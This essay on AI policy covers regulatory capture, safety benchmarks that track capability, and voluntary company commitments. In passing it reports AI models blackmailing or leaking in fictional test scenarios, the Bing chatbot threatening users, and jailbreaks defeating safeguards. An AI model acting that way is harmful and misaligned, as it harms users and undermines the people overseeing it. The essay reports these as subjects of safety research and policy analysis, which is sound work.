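Now the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, which seems harmless because it is slightly below what the companies were already achieving. The generalist can then stop spending on safety, because the law forces the specialist to do the work. The specialist brings the model from 0 to 0.49 alone, which costs it 0.2401 out of its 0.245 share of the revenue. It stays in business because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The product is less safe than before, and the generalist's profit has risen by 31%, to 0.245.

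With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 lowers safety by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both companies a share, some minimum backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire.

Strict rules on both companies do much better in this game. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the final product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it earned without regulation. Both companies would like to promise each other this extra effort, but each would be tempted to cut back once the other had committed, and a law prevents that by making the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. The generalist and specialist have no competitors in the game, so they can't be supporting a strict law to keep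 rivals out.

How far this result applies to real AI laws depends on its assumptions. Laufer and colleagues assume that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and strictly enforce a minimum. They also assume that costs rise with the square of effort, though they expect the proof to work for similar cost curves. They find backfiring in simulations of a version where performance matters too. The most important assumption is that customers pay more for a safer product. A hospital probably would pay more for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers. It has much less reason to pay for a model that is harder to use in a cyberattack on somebody else, so without regulation companies might spend little on that kind of safety, and a weak rule would have little spending to displace.

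Tsoy studied a similar supply chain, but with several downstream firms that compete with each other, and found that a minimum safety level did not backfire. It increased safety investment whether it applied to the model provider or to the firms using the model. Tsoy says the results differ because the earlier game uses a simple cost curve and doesn't directly model competition and bargaining. The order of moves may also matter. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fees, so cutting safety weakens its bargaining position, whereas in the earlier game the companies fix the split before they invest.

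Neither result comes from data on a real law, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Backfiring is therefore a possibility worth checking for when lawmakers draft rules, but a poor general argument against modest ones. The generalist's incentive is easier to recognise in practice. In the interviews by Wei and colleagues, one example of weak regulation was a law that shifts duties from the companies that develop general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them.

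### What policy experts feared in 2024

Those interviews are useful because much of the influence on AI policy happens in private. Wei held 17 online in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The anonymous interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose models at the time. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which mattered most in AI.

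| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers who in turn influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
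| Media capture | Influencing journalists or news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign contributions, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Lobbying filings cover only part of the second row. Agenda-setting, the most common answer, leaves far fewer records. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, and steering debates toward technical details on which the companies had all the statistics. They also worried that companies' own safety policies would become the template for the law.

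Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One, a think tank executive, said AI developers hadn't yet had enough commercial success to think about protecting it. The other, an economist, said the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training a frontier model already keeps small firms out.

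The economist's point still applies to the companies at the frontier, but less to the many firms that build smaller models or adapt existing ones. The executive's point has become much less convincing. R Street now describes a market whose established leaders have profits to defend.

One interviewee thought that some companies could sincerely put public health and safety first. Another said that a large company may support a rule to embarrass competitors that are doing something unpopular, for instance with customers' data.

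Most interviewees also did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debate continues. The US had hardly any law on general-purpose AI in early 2024, so this finding is weak evidence about the laws that states have passed since. The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, but not how much it changed policy. People inside the companies might also have given different answers.

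### The charge against the companies that warn

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the opposite charge in a June 2023 essay on AI (copied in Andreessen, 2023). In a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI", he argued that technology companies promote fears of disaster because they would make more money as a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). On a podcast, he said that under such rules an AI company would need "fleets of lawyers", former government officials on its payroll and staff to work through compliance checklists (reported in Fortune, 2023). These are fixed costs, like the audit in the example above.

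In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", 404 Media reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

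Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said in a statement that the company and the administration "want the same thing", for AI to benefit Americans and for the country to keep its lead, Crypto News Navigator reported. He also mentioned "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", according to Market Briefs. Both men denied bad intentions, but Sacks's argument was also about effects, and a company can believe its warnings and still profit from the laws that follow.

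A better answer is in the terms of the laws. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These duties don't apply to small start-ups, so supporting the bill would be a poor way to drive them out of the market. Sacks could reply that his complaint covered state regulation as a whole, that other state bills reach smaller firms, and that legislators can lower a threshold once a law exists. His charge would then be about the general climate of opinion, which is much harder to test.

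The accusers have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that would have to comply with strict rules, and Wei and colleagues cite him and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the corporate figures whose talk of capture may serve their own business. These interests, like Anthropic's, are a reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it. Bootleggers made money from Sunday closing laws whether or not the Baptists were right about drink. Likewise, proof that Anthropic profits from safety laws wouldn't show that its warnings are false.

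Metcalf (2025) states this worry more carefully in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, defining capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf notes that researchers, politicians and the public all support AI safety rules, but argues for caution because the field has "enormous potential" for capture. Captured safety rules could entrench the leading companies and create barriers that harm smaller developers and the public. Dickinson cites Metcalf for three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: fast-changing technology, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

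AI meets all three of Metcalf's conditions. They explain why companies might get their way, but not what the companies would ask for. A regulator that relies on companies for information could as readily accept a test that is too easy as a licence that is too expensive.

### How to tell the two motives apart

Much of what companies do fits both accounts. Whether a company wants weak rules or wants to shut out competitors, it would support regulation in general, propose its own practices as the standard, and resist liability. The two accounts differ on more specific questions.

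| Question | A company that wants weak rules | A company that wants to shut out competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Who should the law cover? | As few developers as possible, ideally not itself | Small developers as well |
| What should it require? | As little as possible | Costly audits or licences that it can afford and others can't |
| Should one light federal law replace state laws? | Yes | Not if state laws mainly add fixed costs |
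| What about models that anyone can download? | No special interest in restricting them | Restrict them, since they compete with paid products |
| What happens after the law passes? | The company changes little about how it works | Small competitors close and prices rise |

The row on state laws may seem surprising, because companies often say that a patchwork of state rules hurts start-ups most. If so, a leading company that wanted fewer start-ups should be happy to leave the patchwork alone. A company that spends heavily to replace it with a single light standard is more likely trying to lower its own costs. This inference is weaker if the state laws include liability, which a large company would want to escape whether or not it wanted fewer start-ups.

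Wei's interviewees described industry attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to widen its exemption for open-source models. Both changes would have exempted more developers, which is the opposite of what a cartel would need. But the industry includes start-ups and open-source developers as well as market leaders, so this evidence is most informative when we know which company asked for the change.

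A company may also support some clauses of a bill and oppose others. The large developer in the invented market would support the audit, oppose the liability, and want the exemption for small developers removed. Keeping that exemption would cost it $75 million a year in profit, so if it asked to keep it, a wish to shut out competitors would no longer explain its support for the audit.

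## How safety research is used as reputation and as an argument against rules

A company that wants credit for safety can point to its research, and often to a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Outsiders can rarely tell what the score means. Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, studied this in a 2024 paper with the same title as Scholl's post, *Safetywashing*. They asked whether models do better on safety benchmarks because developers have made them safer, or only because more capable models do better at most things.

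### Separating safety from capability

The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. Rescale every test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test dominates because of its units.
3. Combine the 12 results into one capability score per model. Principal component analysis does this by finding the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. That single sum captured 70.8% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.
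4. Rank the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, then compare the two rankings with a Spearman correlation. Identical rankings give 100%, reversed rankings give −100%, and unrelated ones give about 0%.

This small version uses invented scores. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, and a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding flattery |
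|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | −2 | 35 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 48 | 30 | 74 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 75 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 0.5 | 62 | 66 | 55 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 2 | 80 | 41 | 40 |

The analysis weights the two ability tests equally because there are only two and their scores tend to rise together. Both tests have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 14.1, so model B's standardised scores are −0.71 for maths and 0 for reading. Adding these and dividing by √2 gives −0.5.

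For five models, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6*S*/120, where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Only B and C swap places on truthfulness, so *S* is 2 and the correlation is 90%. The same formula gives 10% for jailbreaks and −90% for flattery. A company that replaces model D with model E can accurately announce that truthfulness rose from 62 to 80. Model E is also more capable, easier to jailbreak, and more likely to flatter its users.

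The real correlations varied just as widely:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats age, gender and racial groups alike | 33.2% |
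| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Pairs of ordinary ability tests correlated at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as ability tests track one another. Around half of all the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The computing power used to train a model predicted its ETHICS rank almost as well as its capability score did. Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors, had helped to create ETHICS.

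How strongly a calibration measure correlates with accuracy can depend on the formula. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated at 95.5% with accuracy because it reflects both accuracy and calibration. A measure of calibration alone correlated at only 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways that ordinary progress comes to look like safety progress. Work is labeled safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Companies report scores that rise with capability in order to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. Researchers also describe their work as safety research to win grants. One example in the paper involves BBQ, a test of social bias in which some questions state the answer in the passage. Google DeepMind reported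 results on these questions as a safety metric, although the test's creators included them only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. The paper doesn't measure how common the three practices are.

The paper proposes giving credit only for "differential" progress, meaning safety gains beyond what greater capability would bring by itself. If a new training method raised model D's truthfulness score from 62 to 75 without changing its maths and reading scores, the gain would count. The paper also recommends that creators of new safety benchmarks publish their correlation with capability and look for properties that don't correlate with it.

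### What a high correlation shows

A safety benchmark can measure something that matters even if its scores rise with general capability. If a more capable medical chatbot gives fewer false answers, its patients are safer, whether or not a safety team made the improvement. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They argue that when a real safety property improves with scale anyway, researchers should work on problems that don't. The correlations between capability and benchmark scores support that advice and scepticism about who deserves credit, but they don't show that a truthful model is no safer.

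The correlations may also exist because newer models tend to be more capable and may have had more safety training. Safety and capability would then rise together even if neither caused the other. A commenter made this point on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong summary of the paper by four of its authors (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and might not hold for later models. Another commenter noted that a correlation ignores the size of the gain. If the five invented models all scored between 60 and 61 on truthfulness, the correlation could still be 90%, but the difference would be too small to advertise.

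The sample is smaller than it looks, too. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of one family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5.

Negative correlations need as much care. WMDP tests whether a model knows things that could help someone build a weapon, so a model that knows more biology will almost inevitably score worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out more generally that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than the much older GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 can do more harm. That greater capacity for harm is a real risk, but it is little evidence of whether the developer's safeguards work.

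Newer tests confirm part of the 2024 result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, about half of them released after October 2024. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category, though the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result in a commercial release, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception and seemed to measure something distinct. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

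Results are less consistent for agents, AI systems that act through tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Knowledge scores had a 60% correlation with success on customer-service tasks, but only 8% with resistance to jailbreaks and −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With about 40 models, the last two figures changed to 34% and −16%. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, −64% among seven models, disappeared among 18, so someone who wanted a striking correlation could probably produce one by selecting a few models.

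Wang and colleagues also found that models from different companies can have similar knowledge scores but very different safety scores, which makes it hard to believe that safety simply comes with capability. They identified one benchmark, R-Judge, whose scoring rule requires almost no ability. It asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

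### Which safety topics companies choose

If companies get credit for safety research in general, they have reason to choose the kinds that also help their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into topics. For each topic, it considered three incentives: reputation, compliance with present or future regulation, and making products more useful.

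The largest group, 31 papers, was about training models on human feedback. Researchers first developed the best-known technique for safety, but it also makes a chatbot much better at doing what customers ask. MT-Bench, which measures roughly that ability, is one of the benchmarks that closely track capability. Another 19 papers were on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Customers rarely notice such work, but it impresses technical recruits and would help a company comply with laws that require explanations of AI decisions. Ten papers were on robustness, or reliable behaviour on unusual inputs, which lets companies sell to customers who can't tolerate mistakes.

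Only three papers studied the tendency of AI systems to seek power. Delaney and colleagues think companies gain little from researching this now, because the danger is mostly from future systems and preventing it might make agents worse at long, ambitious tasks. They named three other topics that companies were unlikely to study without outside money: interactions among many AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are small demonstrations of bad behaviour such as deception.

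Nine papers covered safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies. A company's incentive to do this research can conflict with its quality, because the company has to pass the tests it designs. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, since companies may prefer testers with easier tests.

The count leaves out unpublished work, some of which companies have good reason to keep private, such as defences that attackers could study. It also weights minor and major papers equally. Incentives haven't been decisive since then, either. The fictional blackmail scenarios that Wang's team used came from a 2025 study led by Anthropic researchers, and they are close to being model organisms. Still, a long list of safety papers is poor evidence that companies are making sacrifices when 31 of the 80 were on a topic that improves the product.

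### Research that changes what regulators do

Safety research can also affect the law. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing networks and copyright. Mechanisms of avoidance put an activity beyond the reach of an existing law, while mechanisms of change influence future laws.

Their examples of avoidance are mostly privacy technologies. Federated learning, for example, trains a model on users' own devices and sends only the resulting updates to the company. In 2021 Google told the European Union that prioritizing such methods would make it difficult to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" in the draft AI Act, because the company wouldn't handle the data directly. Keeping users' data from Google in this way also makes its training harder to inspect.

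Yew and Judge describe three mechanisms of change:

- **Open releases.** Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law exempts many free and open-source systems, though not those in high-risk uses. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Nobody has settled what "open" means for an AI model, so a company may be able to claim the lighter rules and still keep its training data secret.
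- **Alignment methods.** In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model checks outputs against a written list of principles. A unit of the European Parliament wrote that the method "ensures" the AI follows its rules. A regulator who believed that might see less need for human oversight, and automated checks can make it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.
- **Evaluations.** Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks, yet also describe the science of testing as too young for binding law. Each new round of research then strengthens the case for the voluntary approach.

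Yew and Judge object to evaluating a technology only by the purpose its maker advertises. They don't claim that any of these techniques fails to protect people. Encryption, for example, keeps messages private even if it also spares a company from answering subpoenas.

They compare company documents with laws and drafts, which shows what companies asked for and, in some cases, that they got it. The comparison can't show that the requests caused the outcome. For example, many open-source developers with no ties to Google also wanted the EU exemption. The alignment example is the weakest because it depends on a few words in one unit's documents. The evaluations example is much stronger, since the companies made the argument in writing.

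### Too young for law

According to Yew and Judge, OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "the science of AI risk evaluations is nascent" and urged governments to help it mature. A year later Anthropic made a similar point about SB 1047.

The argument is that a law requiring a model to pass a safety test needs a test that detects the danger, and researchers are still inventing such tests and disagree about which ones work. If legislators choose one now, companies may have to keep passing it long after it has proved to be a bad test. On this reasoning, governments should pay for better science first and write detailed requirements later.

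The benchmark studies support this argument. If California had required a minimum score on TruthfulQA in 2024, companies could have met the requirement by training larger models, which they were doing anyway, and then advertised their compliance with a safety law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that SB 1047's "precise tests would be too rigid" and would soon go out of date.

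Weak tests are also a problem for voluntary safety. If nobody can yet measure a danger well enough to write a law about it, a company can't measure it well enough to assure the public that its model is safe. Companies have a partial answer, which is that they can replace a bad test much faster than a legislature can. That supports flexible rules, perhaps with an agency that updates the tests, but it doesn't explain why companies alone should decide.

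Anthropic's letter was less hostile to regulation than the quotation suggests. Anthropic (2024) did write that the young science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", but the next sentence began "On the other hand" and described the benefits of pushing companies to invest in that science. Both sentences came from a passage on advancing the science of risk reduction that praised the bill's incentives. Yew and Judge quote only the first half in their introduction, though they give both halves later. Anthropic also wrote in the letter that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. Anthropic had helped to shape those amendments, so the letter shows that it would accept a law it had softened.

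In 2025 Anthropic used the argument to support a different law, endorsing SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill.

### When missing evidence is a reason to act

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls to wait for evidence can keep that evidence from becoming available. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and the industry employs or funds much of the research community. The paper also cites the 2024 benchmark correlations as a reason to distrust existing measurements, so both supporters and opponents of delaying regulation can use that finding.

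Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more evidence to a "deny and delay playbook" from earlier fights over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, when industries used scientific uncertainty to postpone regulation. They also criticise a 2024 article in which 17 researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before strict AI policy. Five of the 17, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had company ties that the article didn't list. The article was later updated to say that some affiliations were missing, but not which ones.

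The comparison with tobacco shows that the argument is useful to companies with something to hide, but not that everyone who makes it is hiding something. Medical evidence against smoking was strong by the mid-1960s, while nobody in 2024 could point to a mass-casualty event caused by an advanced AI model. Casper and colleagues themselves caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group.

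The paper's most useful idea is the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. Uncertainty can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone incident reports, because they reduce the government's uncertainty. The paper lists 15 goals for process regulation, including protection for whistleblowers and records of shutdown procedures, and legislators can pursue any of them without first deciding which danger is the most serious.

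People who fear premature rules object partly to their cost. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told SB 1047's author that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The firm had a stake in saying so, and SB 1047 required much more than paperwork. Casper and colleagues answer that process rules cost much less than bans, and that large developers had already promised to do some of the most burdensome things such rules would require. But they go too far in calling the downside of registration "practically negligible", at least for small companies that the law doesn't exempt.

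The other reply is that disclosure is a slippery slope, because reports could give legislators grounds for stricter laws or injured people grounds to sue. Casper and colleagues agree that this could happen and see nothing wrong with it. If the reports lead to stricter laws, it will be because they revealed something worth knowing. A company might reasonably worry that legislators would misread a frightening test result, but that is a reason to explain the result rather than withhold it.

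When a company says the science is too young, it matters a lot what the company would accept in the meantime. Anthropic accepted SB 53, which mostly regulates process. OpenAI opposed it, although a disclosure law would have produced some of the evidence that OpenAI had said was missing. SB 53 still collects less information than Casper and colleagues wanted. They want developers to register frontier systems even if the public can't use them, which would include the models in the Hugging Face incident that SB 53 missed.

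## How voluntary commitments can take the place of law

AI companies that say the science is too young for binding rules usually offer voluntary commitments in the meantime. These are public safety promises that no law enforces. They may protect people until legislators act, or they may lead legislators to decide that no law is needed. Economists studying pollution had worked out how voluntary commitments can prevent legislation long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

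### Doing just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts, like Stigler's theory, from the cost of organising. In its model, citizens campaign for a law only if it would improve on what companies already do by more than the campaign costs. Companies anticipate this, so they may improve their conduct just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. This is similar to keeping a rival out of a market, except that companies do it by making citizens better off rather than by making entry less profitable.

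A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much voluntary safety is enough to take the place of a law. Suppose each point of extra safety is worth $10 million a year to the public, and reaching *z* points costs the industry *z*²/20 million dollars, so each further point costs more than the last. A law would require 60 points, which would bring the public $600 million and cost the industry $180 million. Campaigning for the law costs $200 million.

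If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns, wins the law and ends up $400 million better off. If the companies voluntarily reach 40 points, the law would add only 20 more, worth $200 million to the public. A campaign would cost just as much, so the public doesn't campaign. It still gets $400 million worth of safety, so it is as well off as it would have been with the law. The companies spend $80 million instead of $180 million.

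| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary safety that prevents it | Public's net gain | Industry's saving compared with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50 points | $500 million | $55 million |
| $200 million | 40 points | $400 million | $100 million |
| $400 million | 20 points | $200 million | $160 million |
| $600 million | None | None | $180 million |

The public can do better than break even if the campaign might fail. With a 50% chance of success, a $200 million campaign has an expected benefit of $300 million, for a net gain of $100 million. The companies now need only 20 points to prevent the campaign, but the public is certain to get those points, which are worth $200 million. The industry's expected cost falls from $90 million to $20 million. Maxwell and colleagues likewise identify conditions under which self-regulation benefits both sides, once the costs of influencing policy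 are counted.

The public loses when it can't see how much safety the companies deliver. If they announce 40 points and deliver 15, nobody campaigns, and the public gets $150 million worth of safety instead of the $400 million it would have netted from the law. The public suffers the same loss later if the companies do reach 40 points, wait for the campaigners to disperse, and then slip back to 15, which is easier than reversing a law.

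Self-regulation can also hurt people who had no part in the decision. Suppose each point of safety is worth another $10 million to people abroad who can't campaign. Stopping at 40 points instead of 60 costs them $200 million, twice what the companies save. An AI catastrophe could similarly harm people in countries with no influence over American law.

There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Maxwell and colleagues found that American companies cut their toxic releases more where membership in conservation groups had grown. They used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. The direction of this relationship fits the model, though membership could also reflect other pressures, such as customers who prefer cleaner companies.

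The model assumes that citizens calculate correctly. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the American Political Science Review, used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials actually respond. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined, so a pledge signed by all the leading AI companies might reduce demands for a law more than one company's promise would. But the experiments concerned the environment, and people may be harder to reassure about AI.

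### The chemical industry's promise

The best-measured evidence on whether voluntary programmes deliver what they promise comes from the chemical industry. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

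*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the design of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Members signed up to ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to follow these practices but didn't set targets for the results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year and submitted the results with its chief executive's signature, and no outsider had to check them. A board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

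King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They took ten years of reports from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, and compared members with non-members in three steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, then scored the plant on how far it was above or below the prediction.
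3. They combined the plants' scores into one score per company and measured how it changed from year to year.

Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, a test whose result depends only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They therefore advise caution about saying that the programme made members worse, but are more confident that it didn't make them better.

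The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement. After 1990 the rest of the industry cut emissions faster, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. A more innocent explanation is that members reported their emissions more honestly at the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

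King and Lenox blame the result on opportunism. Joining made a careless company look like a careful one, because every member had the same codes and the same logo. According to the account they cite, the American nuclear industry ran a similar programme with much more success, but a government regulator backed it. The industry's institute twice passed its findings to that regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

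Responsible Care later changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry could by then point to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* credits the study with a direct role in the reform. If so, self-regulation improved after outsiders used legally required data to show that it wasn't working.

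### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
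3. protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish what their models can and can't do;
7. study risks to society, such as discrimination;
8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. But nobody set up a way to check whether the companies were keeping them.

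In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept their promises. They used the commitments' own wording to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

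OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%). Anthropic scored 80% and Google 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was about 53%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, at 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right if only five companies scored above zero and none got more than two of the three points.) The highest average, 92.2%, was for identifying AI-generated sound and images, though many companies received credit because they didn't make either.

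A zero in this audit means that the team found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, and some companies had good reason to keep their security arrangements private. The scoring was generous in other respects. For example, Meta got credit for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

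The audit also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, whereas King and Lenox compared members with non-members. No law requires AI companies to publish data equivalent to toxic emissions figures, either. A company that scored 83% may have taken the promises seriously, or it may already have been doing most of what it promised.

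The promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were narrower and easier to check. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The frameworks were to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

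The deadline seems to have had some effect, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the month it fell. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published one in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Grades for companies

The index rates companies by what its reviewers think safety requires, whether or not the companies promised it. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the nine companies from A+ to F. The figures below are average grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3, alongside those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

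| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI could score 83% in one exercise and C in the other because a company can keep most of a modest set of promises and still do much less than experts want. No company scored above D+ in the index's existential safety category, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI.

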